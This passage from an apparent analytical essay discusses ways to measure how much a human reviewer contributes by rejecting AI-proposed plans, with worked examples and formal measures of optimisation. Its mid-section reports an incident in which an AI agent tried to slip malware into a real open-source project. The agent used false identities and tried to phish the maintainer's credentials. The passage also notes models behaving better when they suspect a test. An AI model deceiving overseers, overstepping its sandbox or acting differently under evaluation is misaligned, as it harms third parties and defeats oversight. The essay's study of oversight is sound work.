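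The measures for a single event give different results. When the perfect reviewer meets a catastrophic plan and the AI is silent, her own evidence establishes that the plan is catastrophic, so her share in the information is 1 and rejecting is fully reasonable. A reviewer who never opened the plan would know only the general rate of one catastrophe in 2,000. All three sets of probabilities would then be identical, and her share would again be 0 divided by 0. Approving would also count as fully reasonable, since an unread plan is worth 49.95 on average and a rejection is worth 0. The score takes her information as given, so it doesn't penalize her for not reading the plan.

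The share can be calculated only over many decisions, so suppose the AI offers such a menu repeatedly. Each time, the catastrophic plan is in a random position, and the AI draws a first choice and a reserve at random. The person strikes out the AI's first choice one time in eight, so someone who knows both draws still has 0.54 bits of uncertainty about which plan will go ahead. The position of that plan has an entropy of 3 bits, so her share is 0.54/3, or 18 per cent. Her share would also be 18 per cent if she struck out a plan at random each time. If the catastrophic plan always came eighth and she always struck it out, her share would be 0, because her act would never vary.

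Like selection bits, the share doesn't directly account for how bad a catastrophe is. Severity can affect it only by changing where a rational person sets her cut-off. The decision criterion is the odds against a defect multiplied by a ratio of payoffs. In the rectangle experiment, the odds were 1.5 to 1 and the ratio was 2/3, which gave a criterion of 1. If every payoff had been a thousand times as large, the ratio and the predicted share would have been the same. A reviewer who recognises a catastrophe with certainty doesn't need a cut-off, so for her severity has no effect on the share.

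### Limits, and other ways to divide the credit

Douer and Meyer say their measure requires the person and the machine to behave in a statistically stable way, so that a long record reveals the true probabilities. Those probabilities must come from known properties of the system or from observation. Learning and fatigue break the stability condition, and so would any update to an AI that changed what it proposes. Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation over time to see whether the result stabilizes, and checking how much it changes when the inputs change. The model also does not account for how long a person has to decide.

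*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) defines a different information share for texts and other material that an AI produces from a person's input. The share is the fraction of the finished output's surprisal that disappears once the person's input is known. Unlike the ResQu share, it can be computed for a single output. In the menu example, the rejection reduced a surviving plan's surprisal from 3 bits to 2.81, so the person contributed 0.19 bits out of 3, or about 6 per cent. If she had ordered a particular plan, she would have contributed 100 per cent, whichever plan it was.

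*An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I* (2026) measures how far a human's and an AI's habits of choice diverge, on a scale from 0 to 1. It uses that number as the probability that the human will step in, so the divergence predicts rejection rather than measuring credit. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) uses a causal model of the decision to compare what each party did with something else that party could have done. Its formula includes a discount based on the expected cost of deciding under each alternative, whereas ResQu's formula doesn't include costs directly.

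People's own judgements aren't neutral between humans and machines either. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment that swapped the usual roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human carried them out. The AI told the human either to make money by hacking bank accounts or only to make money. Participants judged the human as more causal and more blameworthy in these swapped roles, which the paper notes fits earlier findings that people blame a system less than a human for the same decision. The ResQu formula contains only entropies, so it would give a human and a second machine the same share if their answers had the same pattern.

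*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted mathematics, doubts that percentages are worth giving. It argues that a split between human and machine has no stable meaning unless one specifies the quantity being measured. ResQu does specify one, but the paper's other objection, that contributions can depend on each other, still applies. For example, a human's reformulation of a problem can make an AI's lemma possible, and the lemma can then allow the human to finish the proof. The paper recommends explaining what the human and the AI each did, and identifying the substantial parts that the AI helped to develop.

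## How large is the difference in outcome, and compared with what?

The *outcome difference* depends on how bad the catastrophe is, unlike the selection bits in a rejection or a perfect reviewer's share of the decision. It is one expected value minus another, so it is measured in units of value rather than in bits or percentages. The two invented examples supply every number needed to calculate it. For a real rejection, one has to decide which alternative to subtract and then find out its expected value.

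### Rejecting the worst plan and picking the best

In the menu example, the AI's unsupervised pick has an expected value of (700 − 100,000)/8, or −12,412.5. Once the person rejects the catastrophic plan, the expected value is 100, so the difference in outcome is 12,512.5.

That figure averages two cases. Seven times in eight, the AI would have picked a harmless plan anyway, and the rejection gains nothing on average. One time in eight, it would have picked the catastrophic plan, and the rejection improves the outcome by 100,100.

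Picking the best plan, rather than only rejecting the catastrophic one, would bring the full gain of 12,518.5, only 6 more than the rejection. That choice takes 3 bits of selection. The first 0.19 bits reject the catastrophe and bring 99.95 per cent of the gain, and the other 2.81 bits bring the rest.

This split depends on rejecting the catastrophe first. Suppose she instead spends her first two bits ruling out six harmless plans, leaving only the best plan and the catastrophic one. The AI's random pick is then worth −49,947, four times as bad as before she started, because the chance of disaster has risen from 1/8 to 1/2. Her last bit, which rejects the catastrophic plan, gains 50,053.

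Rejecting a harmless plan does damage for the same reason. Whichever harmless plan she rejects, the chance of the catastrophe rises from 1/8 to 1/7, which lowers the expected outcome by about 1,787, one seventh of what the right rejection gains. Yudkowsky's measure, by contrast, gave more weight to mistakenly rejecting the best plan.

In the gate example, refusing a catastrophic plan changes the outcome from −100,000 to 0, a difference of 100,000. Refusing an ordinary plan by mistake loses 100. Approving a plan makes no difference, because the AI would have carried it out anyway. A perfect reviewer makes an average difference of 50 per plan, so her expected difference over 1,000 plans is 50,000. If none of them is catastrophic, her actual difference is zero.

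### How the gain depends on the AI

The same calculation works for any menu with one catastrophic plan. Let q again be the probability of the catastrophe, C the worth of the catastrophic plan, and A the average worth of the others. Without the person, the expected value is qC + (1−q)A. After her rejection it is A. Subtracting one from the other leaves

gain = q(A − C),

the probability of the catastrophe times the gap between it and the average remaining plan. In the menu example the gap is 100,100. The table varies q and leaves the plans as they are.

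| Probability q of the catastrophe | Selection bits in the rejection | Gain from the rejection | Rejection's share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 0.000014 | 1.0 | 14% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.0014 | 100.1 | 94% |
| 1/8 | 0.19 | 12,512.5 | 99.95% |
| 1/2 | 1 | 50,050 | 99.99% |
| 1 | infinite | 100,100 | 99.99% |

Bits and gain both rise with q, but only the gain has a ceiling. As the chance of a disaster rises from one half to one, the gain from stopping it doubles, while the number of bits goes from one to infinity.

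The person adds as much by picking the best plan as by rejecting the worst one when q is about one in 16,700. If the AI is safer than that, as it is at the safe end of the table, she adds more by picking, provided she can tell a plan worth 106 from one worth 104.

The formula assumes that a rejection leaves the AI's preferences among the other plans unchanged. If the AI instead responded to a rejection by choosing a plan almost as bad, A would be lower and the gain would shrink.

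### Choosing the baseline

So far the baseline has been what the AI would have done without the person. Two other baselines are the worst thing she could have done and the best alternative to what she did. Both depend on her powers. The table gives the outcome difference for rejecting the catastrophic plan in the menu example, first for a person who can only reject one plan or do nothing, and then for one who can also pick a plan outright.

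| Baseline | She can only reject or do nothing | She can also pick a plan |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI would have done without her | 12,512.5 | 12,512.5 |
| The worst she could have done | 14,300.9 | 100,100 |
| The best alternative to what she did | 12,512.5 | −6 |

If she can only reject plans, the worst she can do is reject the best one, which leaves an expected value of −14,200.9. If she can also pick a plan, the worst she can do is pick the catastrophe. Her best alternative also changes, from doing nothing to picking the plan worth 106, which makes the last figure negative. The same rejection can therefore score anything from −6 to 100,100.

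The worst-option baseline usefully reflects how much harm the person could have done, but it also gives her credit for every harm she refrains from causing. For example, it would credit every bus passenger who doesn't grab the steering wheel with saving the bus.

The best-alternative baseline is close to what economists call opportunity cost, and it suits judging whether she decided well. The score of −6 correctly shows that a person who could pick any plan should not have settled for rejecting one. But the baseline is a poor measure of how much she affected the outcome. If the screen had two buttons that both rejected the eighth plan, the best alternative to pressing one would be pressing the other, and her credit would fall to zero.

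People usually want to know what would have happened without oversight, and the no-person baseline comes closest to measuring that. But under this baseline, a developer could increase the reviewer's measured contribution by making the AI more reckless, since the gain grows with q, even though the result after her rejection would still be worth only 100. The outcome difference therefore can't be used to grade the whole system, because a large difference may mean a good reviewer, a dangerous AI or both.

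### Padded menus

Suppose the eighth plan is filler, so absurd that the AI would never carry it out, and the probability q is therefore zero. If the person rejects the plan, the no-person baseline gives a difference of 0, because one of the seven harmless plans would have gone ahead anyway. If she could have picked the absurd plan, the worst-option baseline gives a difference of 100,100. With that baseline, anyone who wanted to show that people had averted great harm could easily do so by adding terrible plans for them to refuse.

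*Towards Measures of Optimisation* reports a similar problem with a measure that values each outcome by how much better it is than the worst one. The score changes if a disaster with no chance of happening is added to the list of outcomes.

The best-alternative baseline withstands padding when the menu contains at least two real plans, but it too fails when there is only one. If one plan is worth 100 and the other two are worth −100,000 each, a person who must choose one and takes the sensible plan is again credited with 100,100, because her alternatives are all absurd. Yet if the AI would have carried out the sensible plan anyway, she made no difference to the outcome.

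People who advise presidents face the same temptation. The Harvard Crimson's *Kissinger in the White House* describes how Richard Nixon wanted options and dreaded getting a single recommendation that he could only accept or reject, since it was often a compromise among agencies that had kept their disagreements from him. His adviser Henry Kissinger and Kissinger's staff screened the agencies' recommendations before they reached him. But a list of options need not give a president more say, because an official who favours one policy can put it between two that no president would accept.

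A person can see from the menu that a plan is terrible, but not how likely the AI was to carry it out, so they can't tell whether the menu is padded. To find out, someone has to observe what the AI does when nobody is there to refuse.

### A malicious code change on GitHub

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network and let them use the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source program, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. The agent had wrongly connected the program with the exercise. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes its plan to infect the program, wait for an automatic update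 to install the infected version on a machine inside the exercise, and then take over that machine.

The proposed change hid the malware behind a working bug fix. It could go in only with the approval of the program's maintainer, who refused even though the agent created false identities to press for approval. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, but it says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

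Had the maintainer approved the change, it would have compromised anyone working on the program's code and anyone who later downloaded its installers, according to The Hacker News. Had she ignored it, the code would still have stayed out, at least for a while, because a proposed change on GitHub, the site that hosts the program, doesn't go in if nobody responds. In the gate example, by contrast, a plan goes ahead if nobody responds. The refusal may therefore have made little difference compared with doing nothing, but a large one compared with a project where every proposed change went in automatically. "Without the person" can mean without her act, as when she ignores the change, or without anyone in her position, as in the automatic project.

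Doing nothing would also have carried some risk. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent also emailed the maintainer to try to steal the credentials it needed to approve the change itself. The maintainer had help spotting the malware from Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas who had posted a warning on the program's page, according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026). The agent used two accounts to insist that Demir was mistaken, and he began to doubt himself before he confirmed his finding. Nobody knows whether the maintainer would have refused the change without him, but how much credit each deserves is a separate question from how large the difference in outcome was.

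To put a figure on the refusal, one would need to know:

- the probability that the code would have gone in otherwise;
- the number of people it would have reached;
- the harm to each of them;
- the worth of the bug fix that the maintainer turned down along with the malware.

The last is probably small. The number of people is uncertain because no infected version came out. The harm to each is even harder to estimate, since the agent was targeting a machine in the exercise and might have left other people's machines alone. AISI also stopped all the runs within an hour of its first alert, which might have limited the damage.

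Researchers have measured how likely the agent was to attack, which is part of the first quantity. AISI describes one such code submission in 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about 2 per cent. Anthropic later restarted the run from a particular point in its record. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of these replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

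In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started their replays later still, when the agent was about to submit the code. The replays had no internet access, and a simulator supplied the responses to the agent's actions. They also edited the agent's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With all 16 added, the agent continued the attack in every trial. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

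The probabilities of about 2, 83 and 100 per cent are compatible because each is measured from a different moment. But the gain from the refusal is proportional to the probability, so, other things being equal, it is about 40 times as large if the baseline starts just before the submission as if it starts at the beginning of a run. These figures measure only how likely the agent was to attack, not how likely the attack was to get past a less careful maintainer.

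### Whose values, and at what price?

Unlike a count of bits, the difference in outcome depends on the value assigned to each plan, and people can disagree about those values. Someone who values the eighth plan at −1,000 instead of −100,000 gets a difference of 137.5 for the rejection. Someone who values it at 200 thinks it is the best plan on the menu, and calculates that rejecting it made the outcome worse by 12.5.

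One reply is to repeat the calculation using the values of each person with a stake in the result. If every figure is positive, they all agree that the rejection helped, though not on how much. Another reply is to choose the values that fit the question. The person's own values, even bad ones, are right if control means getting what one wants, while the public's values are right for judging whether a reviewer protects the public.

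The size of the outcome difference also depends on the unit of worth. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty fixes a person's utilities only up to a choice of zero point and unit, so only ratios of differences in utility are meaningful. The zero point cancels in subtraction, so adding 1,000 to the worth of every plan leaves the outcome difference at 12,512.5. But counting worth in thousands changes it to about 12.5, so the figure means little on its own. The 99.95 per cent share is a ratio of two differences and is the same in any unit. Two reviewers' outcome differences are comparable only if their units are, so a larger figure for one reviewer doesn't by itself show that she had more control.

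The outcome of a catastrophic plan is harder to value than that of an ordinary one. If someone regards the outcome as infinitely bad, rejecting the plan has an infinite gain as long as that outcome had any chance of happening, so stopping a certain catastrophe counts for no more than stopping one that had a one-in-a-trillion chance. Finite values avoid this problem, but they can be little more than guesses. Malicious code inserted into widely used software may do no harm, or it may paralyse institutions across a country, as the NotPetya attack did in Ukraine in 2017. An average over such cases depends mostly on the few worst ones, which are the hardest to value.

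Some conclusions still hold without an exact value for the worst outcome. In the menu example, rejecting the eighth plan gains more than then picking the best remaining plan, as long as the eighth is worth less than 52. The rejection accounts for at least 99 per cent of the full gain if the eighth is worth less than about −4,650. Two people who value the eighth plan at −10,000 and −10 million would disagree about the gain by a factor of about a thousand, but they would agree that nearly all of it came from the rejection.

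### When the probability is tiny and uncertain

For a well-trained AI, q may be very small, and the calculated gain is only as reliable as the estimate of q. If that estimate is ten times too high, the calculated gain is too.

Someone who is unsure about q can still calculate the gain, because only the average of q matters. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that the AI would never carry out the catastrophic plan, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would do so one time in 100. The average is one in 1,000, and the gain is 100.1, just as if she were certain of that rate. But the whole gain comes from the 10 per cent chance that the AI would ever carry out the plan. If she lowers that chance to 1 per cent, which she might do after one conversation with the AI's developer, the gain drops to about 10.

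Trial runs narrow the range slowly. Suppose an AI completes 2,000 unsupervised runs with the same menu without ever carrying out the catastrophic plan. If q were as high as one in 670, this would still happen about 5 per cent of the time. The gain from a rejection could therefore plausibly be anything from 0 to about 150. It would take about 50,000 clean runs to show with similar confidence that the AI is safe enough for picking to matter more than rejecting.

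Asking the AI about the plan can't replace the runs. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 directly, it often answered that the attack would harm real people and was outside the exercise. But it attacked in the replays, where it had the same information.

The runs can also mislead if the AI recognises them as tests. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of the replays because it recognised simulations so often that they could not be confident in the results. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays, and the researchers suspect this was partly because it reasoned more often that it might be undergoing an alignment test. If a model holds back only when it suspects a test, its measured q will be close to zero, and anyone who relies on that figure will conclude that a person who refuses its plans in ordinary use makes almost no difference.

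## Can one number count both the bits and the stakes?

A rejection has nearly the same number of selection bits whether the plan would have lost 10 or 10 million, and the outcome difference doesn't show how small an intervention produced the gain. Several people have looked for a single quantity that reflects both the bits and the stakes. This would be easy if a few bits could only ever make a small difference to the outcome, because the number of bits would then also roughly measure the stakes.

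### How much value can a few bits move?

Bits do limit the change in value when losses and gains have limits. Let R be the gap between the best and the worst possible outcome, and let D be the KL divergence of the result from the default. D is in *nats* here, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Then

change in expected value ≤ R × √(D/2).

This follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory. Under the inequality, a divergence of D nats can shift at most √(D/2) of the total probability from some outcomes to others. The effect is largest when all of the shifted probability moves from the worst outcome to the best.

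In the menu example, R is 100,106 and the rejection amounts to 0.134 nats (0.19 bits), so the limit is about 25,900. The actual gain is 12,512.5, a little under half the limit, because the rejection shifts only 0.125 of the probability and the inequality permits a shift of 0.258. If the AI were equally likely to pick the catastrophe or a plan worth 100, a person could use the same 0.19 bits to cut the chance of catastrophe from 50 to about 25 per cent, a gain of about 25,300. For rare catastrophes, the limit is much too high. When the probability of catastrophe is one in 1,000, the limit is 2,240 and the rejection gains 100.

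If losses have no floor, R is infinite and the number of bits doesn't limit the gain. Suppose the catastrophe is worth −100 million instead of −100,000, but the AI would pick it only one time in 8,000. The rejection still gains about 12,500, but it now takes 0.00018 bits instead of 0.19. As the catastrophe gets worse and proportionally rarer, the bits approach zero while the gain stays at about 12,500.

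Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result of this kind about a common way of training language models. Developers train the model to score well with a reward model, a learned stand-in for human judgement, and subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the model's original behaviour. They hope that staying close to the original will keep the model from exploiting the reward model's errors very far. Whether this works depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare. If they become rare at least exponentially fast (*light tails*), limiting the divergence also limits the average score, and the possible rise shrinks to zero as the divergence does. If they become rare more slowly than exponentially (*heavy tails*), an arbitrarily small divergence allows an arbitrarily high average score, even if the model becomes no more useful than it was before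 training.

Raising an outcome's probability from q to a larger but still small value a takes roughly a × ln(a/q) nats, so the amount depends on how rare the outcome was by default. Suppose an outcome is worth 1,000 and we make it happen one time in 1,000, which adds about 1 to the average. With an exponential tail, the default probability might be e^−1000, and the change takes about 1 nat. With a tail that falls as the inverse cube of the size, the default probability is one in a billion, and the change takes about 0.013 nats. Making an outcome worth a million happen one time in a million also adds about 1 to the average. This still takes about 1 nat with the exponential tail, but only about 0.00003 nats with the other.

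The same proof works for losses. If an AI's possible losses have heavy tails, a shift in its behaviour of almost zero bits could make its expected loss arbitrarily large, and reversing the shift would remove all the added loss with almost no bits. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed, though they expect that the scores of future models may not be. Nobody has comparable data on the losses from AI plans that people reject.

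In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd prove a limit on entropy instead. Each bit a controller gains by observing a system lets it remove at most one more bit of entropy than the best blind action could. In their simplest case, the system is in state 0 or 1, and the controller can leave it alone or flip it. If the two states are equally likely, flipping it blindly leaves it just as uncertain. Observing the state first provides one bit, and the controller can then flip the system only when it is in state 1. The system always ends in state 0, so one bit of entropy is removed.

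The perfect reviewer in the gate example doesn't reduce entropy, although Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite to control. Before her review, each plan leads to a catastrophe with probability 1/2,000 and to an ordinary result otherwise. Her review replaces the catastrophe with nothing happening and leaves the probabilities the same. If we count only these kinds of outcome, the entropy is 0.0062 bits both before and after, yet her review gains an average of 50 per plan.

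The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth conjectured that observing one more bit allows an agent at most one more bit of *steering*, which he measured by how much an onlooker could learn about the agent's randomly assigned goal from the outcome it brings about. With help from commenters, he found a counterexample. Suppose an agent can send a million-bit message only if it also supplies the right 50-bit password, and otherwise the output is blank. An agent that has to guess the password conveys about a billionth of a bit on average, while one that has seen it conveys a million bits, so 50 bits of observation add nearly a million bits of steering.

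In a smaller version, a long number gets through only if its last binary digit matches a hidden bit. Seeing that bit roughly doubles what the agent can convey, and Wentworth came to expect that doubling is about the most a single bit can do. Another participant saw no reason for any cap. A third thought the password was an unfair example, because the world doesn't work like a lock. The reply was that a little knowledge often has large effects, such as knowing which catalyst to use for making fertiliser. Human approval of an AI's plans is also a lock that people deliberately built, since one yes or no from the reviewer releases or holds back everything the AI put into the plan.

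### Seven requirements and a proof

Bits alone don't reflect stakes, so a combined measure must also include the worth of the outcomes. MacDermott and Oldenziel wrote *Towards Measures of Optimisation* hoping to do for optimization what Shannon had done for information. Later in 2023, they said they wanted a measure that takes the default probabilities, the probabilities after someone acts, and a *utility function*, which gives the worth of each outcome.

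1. *Continuity.* A small change in the probabilities or the worths makes only a small change in the score.
2. *Invariance under scaling.* Multiplying every worth by the same positive number doesn't change the score, so it makes no difference whether one counts in dollars or thousands of dollars.
3. *Invariance under translation.* Adding the same amount to every worth doesn't change the score.
4. *Zero for unchanged expected utility.* An act that leaves the expected value where it was scores zero, even if it changes the probabilities a great deal.
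5. *Strict monotonicity.* If one act leads to a higher expected value than another, it scores higher.
6. *Convex-linearity.* If someone tosses a coin to decide between two acts, her score is the average of the two acts' scores. An act's score is then an average over single outcomes, just as entropy is an average of surprisals.
7. *Interesting and not weird.* This one is informal. The measure should offer insights that expected value doesn't, and it shouldn't collapse when someone adds an impossible outcome to the list.

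MacDermott and Oldenziel proved that the first six allow only one kind of measure:

score = (expected value after the act − expected value under the default) / s.

The yardstick s is a positive number that may depend on the default and the worths, but not on what the person did. The score is therefore the outcome difference expressed in different units.

The proof starts from the fact that any set of probabilities is a mixture of certainties. Convex-linearity therefore makes an act's score the average of the scores for single outcomes. Scaling and translation ensure that these outcome scores don't depend on the unit or the zero point. By strict monotonicity, their averages rank all gambles in the same order as expected value does. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that two sets of worths that rank every gamble alike can differ only in unit and zero point, so the outcome scores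 are the original worths, rescaled and shifted. Doing nothing has to score zero, so the shift must be the default's expected value.

Continuity and scaling, read strictly, conflict when a person is indifferent between all outcomes. Multiplying all the worths by ever smaller numbers never changes the score, but when the worths are all zero, every outcome is equally good and the score has to be zero. The theorem must therefore exclude such people.

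MacDermott and Oldenziel took the result as moderately strong evidence that no measure can satisfy all seven requirements, but left open whether a cleverly chosen yardstick might still be interesting. A commenter on their earlier post had already suggested replacing bits with a score proportional to utility, using as the yardstick either the standard deviation of the worths under the default or the largest possible gain. The second gives a score of 1 for reaching the best outcome. A third option is the gap between the best and worst plans. The table applies all three to the rejection in the menu example and to a milder menu whose eighth plan is worth 92.

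| Yardstick | Eighth plan worth 92 | Eighth plan worth −100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best and worst plans | 0.071 | 0.125 |
| Standard deviation under the default | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Largest possible gain | 0.14 | 0.9995 |

A worse catastrophe would hardly change the last column. Once the loss is much larger than the differences among the other seven plans, making it ten times as large is almost the same as changing the unit. These scores don't depend on the unit, so they level off when the stakes become enormous.

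### Three candidates on the menu

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives a utility-weighted version of Yudkowsky's measure that keeps the logarithm. It sets the value of the worst outcome to zero and measures every other outcome's value from there. The score is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of the default's expected value that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one that happened.

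In the menu example, the catastrophic plan is worth zero on this scale, so it contributes nothing to the expected value. All of the expected value therefore comes from plans at least as good as the one worth 94, which makes that plan's share 1 and its score 0 bits. The catastrophe also scores 0 bits, so avoiding it by reaching the plan worth 94 doesn't raise the score, whereas Yudkowsky's original measure gave 0.19 bits for reaching that plan. The rejection raises the average score from 0.92 to 1.05 bits because the better harmless plans become more likely, but the rise never exceeds about 0.13 bits, however large the catastrophic loss.

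Adding an impossible and terrible outcome moves this score toward Yudkowsky's original one, although the post warns that it could push the score as low as one likes. Suppose we add a ninth plan worth −1 trillion, which the AI would never pick. Relative to that plan, the eight real plans are all worth nearly the same. The score for the plan worth 94 therefore returns to Yudkowsky's original 0.19 bits, which includes credit for avoiding the real disaster.

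In his 2012 post *mathematical measures of optimization power*, Alex Altair wanted constant optimization power to mean that expected utility grows exponentially, so he divided the rate of change of expected utility by its size. For a single act, this becomes the outcome difference divided by the absolute value of the default's expected value. In the menu example, that is 12,512.5/12,412.5, or about 1.01.

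The result depends on where zero is set. If we add 100,000 to the worth of every plan, the same rejection scores 0.14. If we add 12,400, it scores 1,001, and if we add 12,412.5, the calculation divides by zero. The measure also gives about 1.00 for a perfect reviewer in the gate example, whose average gain per plan is 250 times smaller. One commenter on Altair's post argued for a natural zero, having no resources, because something without resources can't do anything. That might suit a machine that accumulates resources, but no plan on a menu clearly corresponds to it.

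Wentworth showed how to express any utility function in bits. Each outcome gets a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility, so an outcome with one more unit of utility is twice as likely. The surprisal of an outcome under these probabilities is a constant minus its utility. Maximizing expected utility is therefore the same as minimizing average surprisal, or the average length of a message in a code designed for those probabilities.

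Counted this way, the rejection in the menu example comes to 12,512.5 bits, which equals its outcome difference and changes with the unit of worth in the same way. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that the number of extra bits is the number of extra units of utility, so the equivalence is exact but doesn't provide a new measure. One commenter thought the scale might still mean something, because real systems may be more likely to choose options that are worth more. The scale would then show how large a difference has to be to have much effect on a system's choices. Nobody in the discussion knew how to find that scale for a given system.

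### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, suggested giving up convex-linearity. His measure starts with a neutral count of how much an act disturbs the world, for which MacDermott and Oldenziel use KL divergence. The score is the smallest disturbance that would have done at least as well:

score = the minimum of D(p‖p′) over every p′ whose expected value is at least the one achieved,

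where p is the default. If an act lowers the expected value, its score is negative, and its size is the least disturbance needed to get back to where things started. Disturbance that brings no benefit earns nothing. Picking one of eight equally good colour schemes takes 3 selection bits, but it scores 0 here.

In the menu example, the value to match is 100, the average after the rejection. One might expect the cheapest way to match it to be the rejection itself, but the divergence is infinite if p′ rules out something that the default allows. The cheapest p′ therefore leaves the catastrophic plan a tiny chance and makes up for it by favouring the better harmless plans. Minimizing the divergence with Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for a minimum under constraints, gives

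p′(x) = p(x) / [1 − θ(u(x) − 100)],

where u(x) is the worth of plan x and θ is the positive number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here θ is about 0.0842. The plan worth 106 then has a probability of 25 per cent, the plan worth 94 has 8 per cent, and the catastrophe has about one in 67,000.

The score is the average, under the default, of log₂[1 − θ(u(x) − 100)]. For the catastrophic plan, the bracketed term is about 8,430, so this plan contributes (1/8) × log₂ 8,430, or 1.63 bits. The other seven plans together contribute −0.08 bits, for a total of 1.55 bits. A loss ten times as large barely changes θ and makes the bracketed term about ten times as large, which adds (1/8) × log₂ 10, or 0.415 bits. If the eighth plan is worth 92, θ is 0.048 and the score is 0.035 bits.

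Selection bits put the result distribution first and the default distribution second. If Garrabrant's formula used the same order, ruling out the catastrophe would no longer take infinitely many bits. The rejection itself would qualify at 0.19 bits, so the minimum could never be higher than that.

| Worth of the eighth plan | Outcome difference | Garrabrant's measure | The same, with the order reversed |
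|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 1 | 0.035 bits | 0.035 bits |
| −1,000 | 137.5 | 0.74 bits | 0.19 bits |
| −100,000 | 12,512.5 | 1.55 bits | 0.19 bits |
| −1 billion | about 125 million | 3.2 bits | 0.19 bits |

The reversed version closely matches a measure that MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed for a different purpose, to score how strongly an agent's behaviour suggests that it is pursuing a given goal. The measure compares how well we can predict the behaviour if we assume that the agent pursues the goal with some degree of competence with how well we can predict it if we assume that the agent acts at random. The score doesn't change with the unit of worth, and for a single choice it can't exceed the logarithm of the number of options. If we treat the choice of which plan goes ahead as the behaviour, the rejection scores 0.19 out of a possible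 3 bits, however bad the eighth plan is.

MacDermott and colleagues also tested their measure in a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal area without going over a cliff. As they enlarged the goal area, the score of the best possible behaviour fell. Easy goals provide little evidence of purpose because random behaviour would often reach them too. Avoiding one plan in eight is an easy goal, since a random pick succeeds seven times out of eight.

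Garrabrant's measure is the only candidate that is in bits, doesn't depend on the unit or zero point of worth, and keeps rising as the catastrophe gets worse. But some of its scores are strange. Picking the plan worth 104 outright scores 2.7 bits, while picking the best plan scores infinitely many bits, because no other distribution does as well. Mistakenly rejecting the best plan scores only about −0.002 bits, although the harm is a seventh as large as the benefit of the right rejection.

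Dropping convex-linearity also has a drawback. Suppose a reviewer rejects the catastrophic plan half the time and otherwise does nothing. Her average gain is half that of a reviewer who always rejects it, but her score is only 0.038 bits, about a fortieth of the full 1.55. Nearly all of the score comes from removing the last bit of risk. That might suit someone who thinks even a small chance of disaster is unacceptable, but it makes the score a poor way to compare careful reviewers with moderately careful ones.

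An impossible outcome can also ruin the measure. If we add a ninth plan worth 1 billion that the AI would never pick and the person can't choose, the p′ that needs the fewest bits gives this plan a probability of about one in 80,000. That raises the expected value to 100 while leaving the probability of catastrophe almost unchanged, and the score of the rejection drops from 1.55 to 0.00002 bits. MacDermott and Oldenziel thought the measure was not obviously weird, but they wanted to exclude this kind of brittleness. Comparing the rejection only with changes that someone could really bring about could fix the problem, but the score would then depend on who decides what was possible.

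### Should the measure reward benefit or difficulty?

One commenter was puzzled by two of the seven requirements, that an act with no gain must score zero and that a larger gain must score higher. Suppose someone who wants to maximize her income can either get a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. Under the requirements, the robbery scores lower, and the commenter asked why one should assume that it takes less optimization power. On the commenter's view, optimization power depends on how hard a state of affairs is to bring about, whatever it is worth to anyone.

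The reply conceded that this is reasonable, but suggested that we may only want to credit useful optimization. If someone robs a bank without enjoying it or making much money, we may not be impressed even if it was difficult. The benefit someone achieves may also indicate how many options she had, because people try to get what they want and rarely seek difficulty for its own sake. That inference is weak for rejections, because a person who prevents an enormous loss may have had only two options, yes and no.

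Difficulty also depends on the task. Another commenter imagined two identical agents, one with an easy task and one with an impossible task. A measure could rate them equally, because they are equally capable, or favour the one that succeeds. The same choice arises with two equally skilled reviewers if one gets a menu with an obvious catastrophe and the other gets a menu with a well-hidden one.

Altair thinks that optimization needs only a ranking of outcomes, and that agents need utility functions to choose between gambles. On that view, a person who rejects one of eight plans needs a utility function, because rejecting it leaves her with a gamble among the other seven. MacDermott and Oldenziel themselves wondered whether the search for a combined measure was misguided, since utility functions may already be the right way to measure optimization.

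The plain logarithm can measure difficulty if we take other reviewers as the default. If only one reviewer in 100 would have recognised the plan as catastrophic, rejecting it for that reason scores log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

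## What is the person's judgement worth before the outcome is known?

Suppose a reviewer in the gate example never reads the plans and rejects 3 per cent of them at random. If she happens to reject a catastrophic plan, she prevents a loss of 100,000, as a perfect reviewer would have, but without knowing what she was stopping. If 1,000 such reviewers each went through 1,000 plans, about 15 of them would stop a catastrophic plan, and a study of only averted disasters would include those 15 and none of the others.

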